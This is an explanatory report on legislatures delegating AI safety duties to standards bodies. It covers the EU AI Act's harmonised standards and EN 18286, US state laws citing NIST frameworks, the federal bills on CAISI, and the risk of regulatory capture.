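# Trust and capture risks when legislatures hand AI safety to standards bodies

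## What it means to hand a legal duty to a standards body

Legislatures that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often write a duty in general terms and leave another organisation, usually a standards body, to work out what satisfies it. A statute may require developers to test a system properly, or to mark machine-generated images, without specifying the test or the mark. This arrangement is called delegation. Regulators have relied on it for decades for everyday products such as batteries and bunk beds. Lawmakers in the European Union (EU) and the United States now use it for the testing of AI systems and for provenance, meaning information about where a piece of digital content came from and how it was made or altered.

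A standard is a published document that sets out agreed technical or management requirements. It has no legal force on its own. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, distinguishes standards, which are optional to follow, from "technical regulations", which are mandatory. A standard can become mandatory when a legislature or agency adopts it.

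Standards bodies come in three kinds. One is the public agency, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department and houses its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST began in 1901 as a measurement institute. It does not regulate, and according to StandardsPortal, a reference site on the US standards system, it has no control over other agencies' standards work.

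The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) is a private association. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that experts join a national standards organisation, usually for a fee that their employer pays, and can then ask to sit on European working groups. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, run the joint committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee has more than 1,000 experts in five working groups, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

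An industry consortium is a group of organisations with a stake in one technology. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes guidelines for making websites accessible to disabled people, is a long-standing example. C2PA, which publishes a specification for signed provenance records, is a newer one.

### How much force a law can lend

A law can lean on a standard in at least five ways, which differ in what happens to a firm that ignores the document.

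The strongest way to give a standard legal force is to make it compulsory. US regulators do this through incorporation by reference, in which a rule names the standard and the standard's requirements become part of the rule. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) records that the Consumer Product Safety Commission did this with UL 4200A, a private standard for products that contain button batteries. A manufacturer covered by the rule breaks the law if it departs from the standard.

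In a weaker arrangement, the law presumes that a firm following the standard has met its duty, while a firm that takes another route has to prove that its route works. The EU uses this method. The European Commission requests a "harmonised standard" to support a law, and once it cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the text get a "presumption of conformity". The standard is formally voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this means much in practice. They cite a 2023 opinion by an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, who thought no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of not following the standard.

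Under a safe harbour, a developer facing a lawsuit or a fine can defeat or weaken the claim by showing that it followed a named framework. Developers that did something else argue about what the duty means in the ordinary way. A legislature can word a safe harbour as a presumption, so the boundary between the two is blurry.

Governments can also write a standard into their purchasing rules. The Access Board, a US federal agency, incorporates web accessibility guidelines into its requirements for technology that federal agencies buy or use. A company with no government customers can ignore these requirements.

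The weakest form is an instruction to "consider" a standard. A firm can read the standard, record that it has done so, and then not follow it. "Comply or explain" is a little firmer, because the firm has to justify its departures openly. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for open AI standards, recommends this approach for lower-risk or fast-changing uses. Here too, a standard's legal form is a poor guide to how much pressure firms face. The same paper cites NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary but became a de facto benchmark for regulators.

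### From a word in a statute to a number in a test report

Suppose a law says, "A developer shall ensure that its AI system has appropriate robustness." Robustness means, roughly, that the system keeps working when its inputs change. The legislature has already used some discretion by choosing the word "appropriate" and by not listing the inputs or harms it had in mind.

A government body then asks a committee for a standard. If the request mentions accidental errors but omits deliberate attacks, the committee has grounds to leave attacks out of the standard. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the AI Act, calls both these committees and the officials who write codes of practice "standardisers", because both turn abstract commands into detailed specifications.

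If the committee decides to measure accuracy under altered inputs, it still has to decide which alterations count, how to combine the results and what score is good enough. For an older technology, it might write down what engineers already do. AI has fewer established practices, and *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) treats the lack of mature, shared methods as a central difficulty.

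A laboratory now tests one system, which answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly. It scores 94% when the questions contain typing errors, 93% when they are rephrased, 92% when irrelevant text is added, 91% when they are in dialect, and 50% with text that an attacker has crafted to mislead it. The average over the five altered sets is 84%, or 92.5% if the committee leaves out attacks. With a pass mark of 80%, the same system passes on either average and fails on its worst result.

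The developer may well run the test itself, in which case it also chooses the questions, the number of attempts the simulated attacker gets, and the version of the system tested. The regulator may receive only a single line, such as "robustness 84%, pass."

Gornet and Maxwell describe a real case of the same problem in measuring whether face recognition works equally well for different groups. Some measures compare the groups for which the system works best and worst, and a slight change in test conditions can change the result a lot. Others use an average, which is more stable but can hide a group for which the system works badly. Both kinds are defensible, and choosing between them means deciding whose errors matter.

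In Circular A-119, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) advises agencies that mainly empirical standards for methods of measurement or testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. A rule about averaging looks like a method of measurement, so the choice that decided the result above could easily escape close scrutiny.

Gornet and Maxwell propose keeping thresholds out of AI standards wherever fundamental rights are at stake, and leaving them to regulators and judges. That would spare committees the hardest value judgements, but companies would have to set their own thresholds until a regulator or court ruled. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that providers already have significant discretion over how they interpret and carry out their obligations under the AI Act.

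### The case for delegation

Much of the relevant knowledge is outside government. Officials could hire some of the people who have it, but that would take time and money. OMB cites both the savings and the access to private expertise as reasons for its policy.

The U.S. Congress wrote that preference into law in the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may decline if this would conflict with other law or be impractical, but its head must then send OMB an explanation. Under Circular A-119, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, and offer due process and a route of appeal. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. If no consensus standard is suitable, the circular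 also asks agencies to consider other standards widely used in the market, which can include those written by consortia.

Agencies seldom use the exception. Reczek counts 83 government-written standards used in place of consensus standards in fiscal year 2024, excluding the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. She treats the agencies' record as a sign that the policy works. That may be right, but the count would also be low if agencies lacked the staff to write alternatives. Agencies did exercise judgement in at least some of the exceptions. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission went beyond the private standard for bunk beds to give children more protection against entrapment.

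Another argument for using standards bodies is speed, since a committee can revise a standard without a new vote in parliament. Some of that speed is lost when a rule incorporates a specific edition, because the old text binds until the agency amends the rule. OMB directs agencies to review such rules to keep them current.

Trade law also encourages legislatures to rely on standards bodies. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows such a standard for a recognised purpose, such as safety, is rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that writes its own AI test instead loses that presumption. The agreement covers products and not services, so it is less clear how far it applies to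 AI that companies offer online.

Deadlock is another possible reason to delegate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links gridlock in Congress to presidents' growing reliance on executive orders and agency rules. Gridlock plausibly favours standards bodies too, because legislators who cannot agree on a specific number may still agree on the word "appropriate".

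Private interests would still be a problem if the work stayed inside government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from AI companies and from established groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

### The case against

Voters cannot remove a standards committee. Gornet and Maxwell point out that in the EU, neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. The Commission can refuse to publish one, but it lacks the staff and technical capacity to examine every draft thoroughly.

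Readers may also have to pay to see the rules, because European standards organisations usually charge for their documents and keep the copyright. Two non-profit groups challenged the Commission's refusal to give them access to four harmonised standards, and in March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The judgment left the copyright in place, and Gornet and Maxwell consider it unclear whether the EU must now publish every harmonised standard or only provide copies on request. US law requires that incorporated standards be "reasonably available" to the people they affect. Many standards bodies address this requirement by offering free read-only copies online.

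The most important objection for AI safety is that companies help write the requirements that will later apply to them, which makes the theory of capture relevant. Industry is the largest group of participants in ISO, the international standards organisation, whose texts make up almost a third of CEN's publications. Consumer associations have no formal right to take part in ISO's work.

### What capture means

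Capture means steering a rule or a rule-maker towards the interests of a particular group and away from the public purpose. The modern theory begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it is subject to, that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit, and that industries often use it to keep out rivals.

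One of Stigler's examples is the limits on truck weight that every American state had in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railroad station, but 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer and the railroads had less to fear. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road quality is a public concern, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. A weight limit can therefore serve both the public and a competitor, and the number alone doesn't show which of them it was meant to serve.

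Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A fifty-year reassessment in the economics magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and commentators diagnose capture too readily. They give the example of Richard Olney, a lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act because he expected the commission it had created to come to share the railroads' view. Generations of writers have quoted the letter as evidence of capture, although it records only a prediction.

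Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is stricter. Capture requires that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, so a rule that happens to suit companies does not qualify.

In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statute to define the public interest, so that capture has occurred when special interests shape policy to serve the industry instead of the purposes the legislature enacted. This test works well for a detailed law but badly for a phrase like "appropriate robustness", because almost any committee text is consistent with it. Vague delegation therefore makes capture harder to prove and possibly easier to achieve.

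Later work focused more on knowledge than on political favours. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage in a decision by submitting large amounts of complex technical material. AI seems prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI meets all three.

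The direct evidence is more mixed. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal requests and proposals about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the simple view that companies overwhelm regulators with citations. It is less relevant to standards committees, whose members draft the text themselves, and citation counts don't show whose arguments prevailed.

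### Four ways delegation can fail

Capture by the regulated industry is only one thing that can go wrong, and the evidence for each failure looks different.

In open industry dominance, the companies under a duty supply most of the drafters and the resulting text suits them. Much of this can be on the record, in membership lists and published drafts. An industry majority among the drafters is not enough to establish dominance, for the reasons Carpenter and Moss give; one also has to show that the text moved away from the law's purpose.

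Concealed influence occurs when someone hides the source, purpose or effect of a contribution from the people who will rely on the standard. A membership list does little to expose it, and companies are not the only possible source. The best-documented suspected case involves an intelligence agency and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a NIST cryptographic standard.

Political redirection happens when a government changes what a standards body works on, or what its documents cover, for reasons other than technical merit. Public agencies are the most exposed to it. An elected government has a fair claim to set priorities and may do so openly, so the warning sign is a change in definitions and findings along with the priorities.

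Non-adoption may be the most common failure. A standard can be sound and honestly made, yet hardly anyone uses it. Uptake, the share of organisations that put a standard into practice, can be far smaller than the share that endorse it. The law requires firms to follow a compulsory standard, but uptake of one they need only "consider" depends on customers, insurers or the firms' own convictions.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. A committee that excluded AI companies would be harder for them to dominate, but it might write tests that developers cannot run or will not use.

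## How the EU AI Act gives private standards legal effect

The AI Act applies its most detailed duties to "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software for sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

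Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The provider must manage the system's risks (Article 9), check the data used to build it (10), document it (11), make it keep logs (12), explain it to the organisations that will use it (13) and let people oversee it (14). Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Under Article 8, providers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Act doesn't describe. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable". *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) suggests that a standard could specify who must judge it acceptable.

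### The Commission's request

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission tells the standards bodies what to write and by when. The Commission adopted its first AI request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, though they could have refused. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had already been meeting for almost two years.

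The European Commission replaced the request once the Act had its final wording. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, covers the same ten areas and ties them to the final articles. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains what its researchers expected in most of these areas.

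| Area | Article | What the standard should pin down |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks to people |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | How to judge whether datasets are representative, correct and complete |
| Logging | 12 | Which events a system must record |
| Transparency | 13 | What the provider must tell organisations that use the system |
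| Human oversight | 14 | How to choose oversight measures and test that they work |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | How to choose, measure and declare accuracy metrics |
| Robustness | 15(4) | How to measure resilience to errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Protections that match the system's risks |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How the provider or an outside body checks compliance |

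Technical documentation has no standard of its own. The Commission expects the other standards to cover it, especially the one on quality management.

The request also limits what the drafters can decide. They must use "risk" to mean the probability of harm combined with its severity. They may borrow from international standards only where those fit the Act's purpose. Each standard needs an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to the Act's articles and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

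### Drafting, voting and assessment

The drafters are volunteers from the national standards bodies, and confidentiality rules bar them from sharing working drafts. They aim for unanimity but accept consensus. The complete draft goes to public enquiry, where the national bodies gather comments from companies, officials and civil society in their countries and pass them to the working group.

Two countries may ask for opposite changes. The drafters can look for a compromise or reject one comment, but the country whose comment they reject may later vote against the standard. Pouget and colleagues point out that the drafters can also drop the disputed material, which may leave a standard that no longer covers everything the Commission asked for.

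The national bodies then vote on the revised text. They can attach only minor edits to a yes vote, so a body that still objects to the substance has to vote no, which can send the text back for redrafting. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

Publication alone gives a standard no special legal force. The Commission must first assess whether the text meets the request and matches the Act. It often hires outside consultants to check standards, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

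### What a citation changes for a company

Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities have to disprove conformity. Suppose a company selling exam-scoring software follows a cited standard on logging. An authority that finds the logs too thin has to show that they break Article 12. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so the logging standard wouldn't help the company if the authority complained about biased training data.

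A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard must work out what the articles require, describe its solution in the technical documentation and be ready to defend it. Textbooks, industry guides and lawyers' opinions can help. Pouget and colleagues note that such material may appear sooner than a standard or suit a particular product better, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

Some companies that don't apply the standards must also pay for an outside assessment. Providers of hiring or exam software assess their own systems whether or not they use a standard, but under Article 43 the provider of a biometric system such as face recognition can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor, called a notified body. Makers of radio equipment faced a similar problem with their cybersecurity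 duties. According to the standards blogger adamleonsmith, nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment until the harmonised standards arrived in 2025.

As a substitute for standards, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", under Article 41. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't match the request or give too little protection to fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no suitable standard and expect none within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption as standards, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Under a recital in the Act (Springlex, 2024), the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity explains a delay.

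By September 2025 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, which gave the European Commission a possible ground for adopting common specifications. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate (European Commission, 2026). It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance. The Ombudsman later closed the inquiry without finding maladministration.

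### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The first AI Act standard to complete the procedure was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. The process took almost three and a half years from the first request to the citation.

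A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and responsibilities through which an organisation controls its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The standard mainly addresses Article 17, which requires providers to have quality management systems. These must include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for designing and testing each AI system, rules for handling data, and ways to monitor AI systems after sale, report serious incidents and communicate with authorities.

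Two international standards, ISO 9001 for general quality management and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, already covered some of what Article 17 requires. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared them with the article and found that neither dealt with serious-incident reports or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation select which controls to apply.

The Commission's more basic objection to ISO/IEC 42001 was that it treats risk differently from the Act. The JRC had warned in 2024 that international AI standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The Act is concerned with harm to other people. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants seriously harms them, but it may pose little risk to the company selling it if nobody notices. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a new one.

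EN 18286 leaves open most questions about the AI system itself. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped with the drafting, lists risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity among the subjects the standard addresses. But a management standard mainly requires the provider to have procedures for them. A provider can have a procedure for testing accuracy and still lack an agreed method for choosing the metric or an agreed minimum accuracy. Those questions belong to the standards for Articles 9 to 15.

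When the European Parliament's research service last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025), on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of those standards available for citation. The rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and was pointing their developers to a code of practice that carries no presumption of conformity.

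In its 2025 request, the Commission described the Article 40 presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But it has treated Article 17 as eligible for the presumption, including when it assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could provide it.

### How late standards moved the law

The 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that schedule, companies would have had more than a year to apply the standards.

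JTC 21 missed the deadline. The replacement request of June 2025 gave it about ten weeks, until 31 August, and it missed that deadline too. Media reports cited by Pouget and colleagues said that by May 2025 the committee's internal timeline already put most of the standards after the August 2026 start date. They also suggested that this first batch would cover only part of what the law required.

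The difficulty of the work seems to have caused much of the delay. The JRC reported in 2024 that the drafters struggled to agree even on which new standards to write and what each should cover. The blogger adamleonsmith writes that the Commission wanted standards in areas where no state of the art existed. Other industries have also waited for standards, and the revision of one cement standard has taken over a decade.

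In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted "exceptional measures" under which a small drafting group would finish the six most delayed drafts before the regular working groups saw them again. In *European standardization in flux* (Journal of Standardisation, 2026), Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented and report that national bodies in Europe and the United States raised concerns. To save time, the standards bodies had suspended part of the consensus process that normally justifies trusting them.

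Legislators then postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says compliance had become more burdensome than expected because of the "delayed preparation of standards" and because member states were late in setting up authorities and arrangements for assessing systems.

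A committee with no legislative power had therefore helped to postpone a law, although Parliament and the member states made the decision. Some governments had their own reasons for wanting more time, and Poland proposed pausing enforcement in June 2025. The difficulty of the committee's work is enough to explain its delay without assuming bad faith. Still, participants who want the duties to apply later now have reason to think that slow agreement can help.

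The replacement request expires on 28 February 2027. Unless JTC 21 finishes the remaining standards by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue another.

### When a private text becomes part of EU law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice define the legal status of these documents. The earlier case began when James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a standard that a private association had written.

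In October 2016 the Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Court relied heavily on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, supervising the work and controlling the publication that gave the text its legal effects. So the Court can rule on what a cited AI standard means, even though no legislature voted on the wording.

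The Court also held that the presumption did not settle the builder's claim, so Irish judges could decide for themselves whether the stone was of merchantable quality under national sales law. By the same logic, following an AI standard may protect a company well against a regulator but less well against a customer who sues for breach of contract.

The ruling made the Commission more cautious. The Court had said that the Commission subjects the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring", and the Commission now accepts this responsibility. It wrote new guidance for its officials on checking standards and moved citations of standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

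If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel, which can cause allergies. The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024 in Public.Resource.Org, reasoning that the rule of law requires free access to EU law.

The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It accepts that it has to disclose standards once it has cited them. But it argues that a standard has no legal effect before citation, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also considers itself obliged to refuse access to preparatory material, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

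This is a reasonable reading of the case law, since the legal effects begin with citation. Under it, however, the public gains the right to read a standard only after the drafters have made their choices. Outsiders can read the draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but they sometimes have to pay for it. In Germany, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80.

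### How much control the Commission keeps

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the proposed AI Act would pass value-laden choices to private standards bodies. That claim can now be tested against the procedure's record.

The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence against a simple version of the claim that the AI Act leaves value choices to standards bodies. Whether "risk" means risk to a company or to the people its system affects is clearly a value choice. Legislators made that choice in the Act, the Commission repeated it in its standardisation request, and the Commission then refused to accept a prominent international standard that defined risk differently.

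The Commission has also followed the drafting more closely than usual. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Once a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

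Hennessy and Mügge studied these controls using more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews. They conclude that the EU has considerable power over standards bodies, partly because it funds them and can withdraw their official recognition. In 2022 the EU changed the law so that only national standards bodies can decide on standards the Commission requests. The Commission had worried that multinational companies held too many votes, particularly in ETSI, the telecommunications standards body. It later gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards.

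Hennessy and Mügge are less certain about what happens in the working groups. Two people involved in JTC 21 described officials intervening when drafts conflicted with the Act, but the researchers treat this cautiously because they could not verify it. They also could not establish whether pressure from the Commission prompted the exceptional measures of October 2025.

The Commission's formal power over the content of standards is limited. It acknowledges that it may not interfere with a standard's technical substance if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements. An official can see that a draft's definition of risk differs from the Act's, but cannot judge a high error rate the same way, because the Act asks only for "appropriate" accuracy.

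The request doesn't solve this problem. For accuracy, the Commission asked for specifications that ensure an "appropriate level" and require providers to select, declare and measure their own metrics. The JRC accepts that standards may be unable to set metrics and thresholds for every system, and wants them to set criteria for choosing well. Pouget and colleagues point out that a food safety standard can give a maximum lead content in parts per million, but say the AI standards will probably have to rely on expert judgement.

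Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were therefore right that many value choices would leave the legislature, but the standards body, JTC 21, will pass a good number of them on to providers. A provider may then pick the threshold for its own product and assess itself against it. The committee could limit this by writing strict criteria, so the wording of the unfinished standards is important.

As a last resort, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. That threat has worked when the alternative was to write a better standard. It will be harder to use as December 2027 approaches, because rejecting a weak standard would leave companies without one when their duties begin. The Commission could write common specifications instead, but it would need to start early enough for companies to use them.

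## How US laws and bills rely on NIST and other standard-setters

The legal weight of NIST's documents on AI risk depends on the wording of the statutes that refer to them, because NIST is not a regulator. American law has no equivalent of the European Commission's citation of standards in the Official Journal.

Colorado and Texas chose NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, or a companion to it. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists desirable outcomes under each. It has no pass mark because each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

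### References to standards in state law

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. An organisation using one had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. This is close to an instruction to consider the framework, because a firm could depart from it for a good reason. The AI RMF had a stronger role in court, where a company that discovered and fixed a violation had a defence if it was "otherwise in compliance with" the AI RMF or one of the alternatives. Legislators have since reopened the act, beginning with a postponement in 2025, so the 2024 wording is useful as an example of drafting but may not reflect current duties.

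Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and either "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or follows another recognised framework. The profile, a companion to the AI RMF, lists more than 200 suggested actions.

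"Compliance" doesn't fit either document well, because both only make suggestions and NIST doesn't certify anyone. A judge would have to decide how many of the 200 actions amount to substantial compliance, probably after hearing experts for each side. Because both legislatures refer to the latest version, NIST can also change the content of the defence without a vote in Colorado or Texas. That keeps the law current, but a political change to the framework in Washington would also carry over into state law.

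California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't name NIST, and a developer could probably satisfy this clause by describing a modest approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a stricter requirement than the statute does, saying the frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards.

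SB 53's stronger provision requires developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer promises to run a particular NIST test for biological weapons risk before every release and then skips it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though NIST never required the test. A competitor whose framework doesn't mention the test wouldn't face that penalty for skipping it. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, although they can be criticized for publishing a thin framework.

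New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

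An audit of an AI developer against its own framework can show that the company kept its promises, but not that the promises were good enough. Financial auditors can check companies against accounting standards. Frontier AI has no equally settled body of rules, so much of the federal debate is about who should write them.

### CAISI's weak legal footing

The obvious federal candidate is CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. Congress has never established it in law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department. A later secretary could presumably close it or change its purpose without an act of Congress.

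H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the centre a statutory basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went to committee, would have the centre test AI systems by voluntary agreement and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. It would deny the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The director would also have to assess whether companies were adopting the standards and what was stopping those that were not. These assessments would provide evidence on uptake, which is often missing.

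The bill would protect companies that cooperate. If a developer gave the centre information, federal and state officials could not use it to regulate the related activity, and the centre could not publish it without the developer's consent. This is a sensible way to encourage disclosure to an agency that cannot demand it. But if a developer told the centre about a dangerous flaw, a state regulator would have to learn of the flaw some other way before acting.

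The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the "up to $10 million" that Congress appropriated for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

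In the Senate, S. 3952 would also establish the centre in law and have it write voluntary testing standards. Its sponsors are Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

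Giving CAISI a mandatory role would not help much if it remained small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that would require a CAISI evaluation before each release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

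### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan began with a broader draft in June, the Great American AI Act. It would have made CAISI a statutory body and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Their narrower follow-up bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

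The bill does not mention CAISI. It would give the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce, but would have no vote on this one. An administration that wanted to redirect the office would face one fewer obstacle.

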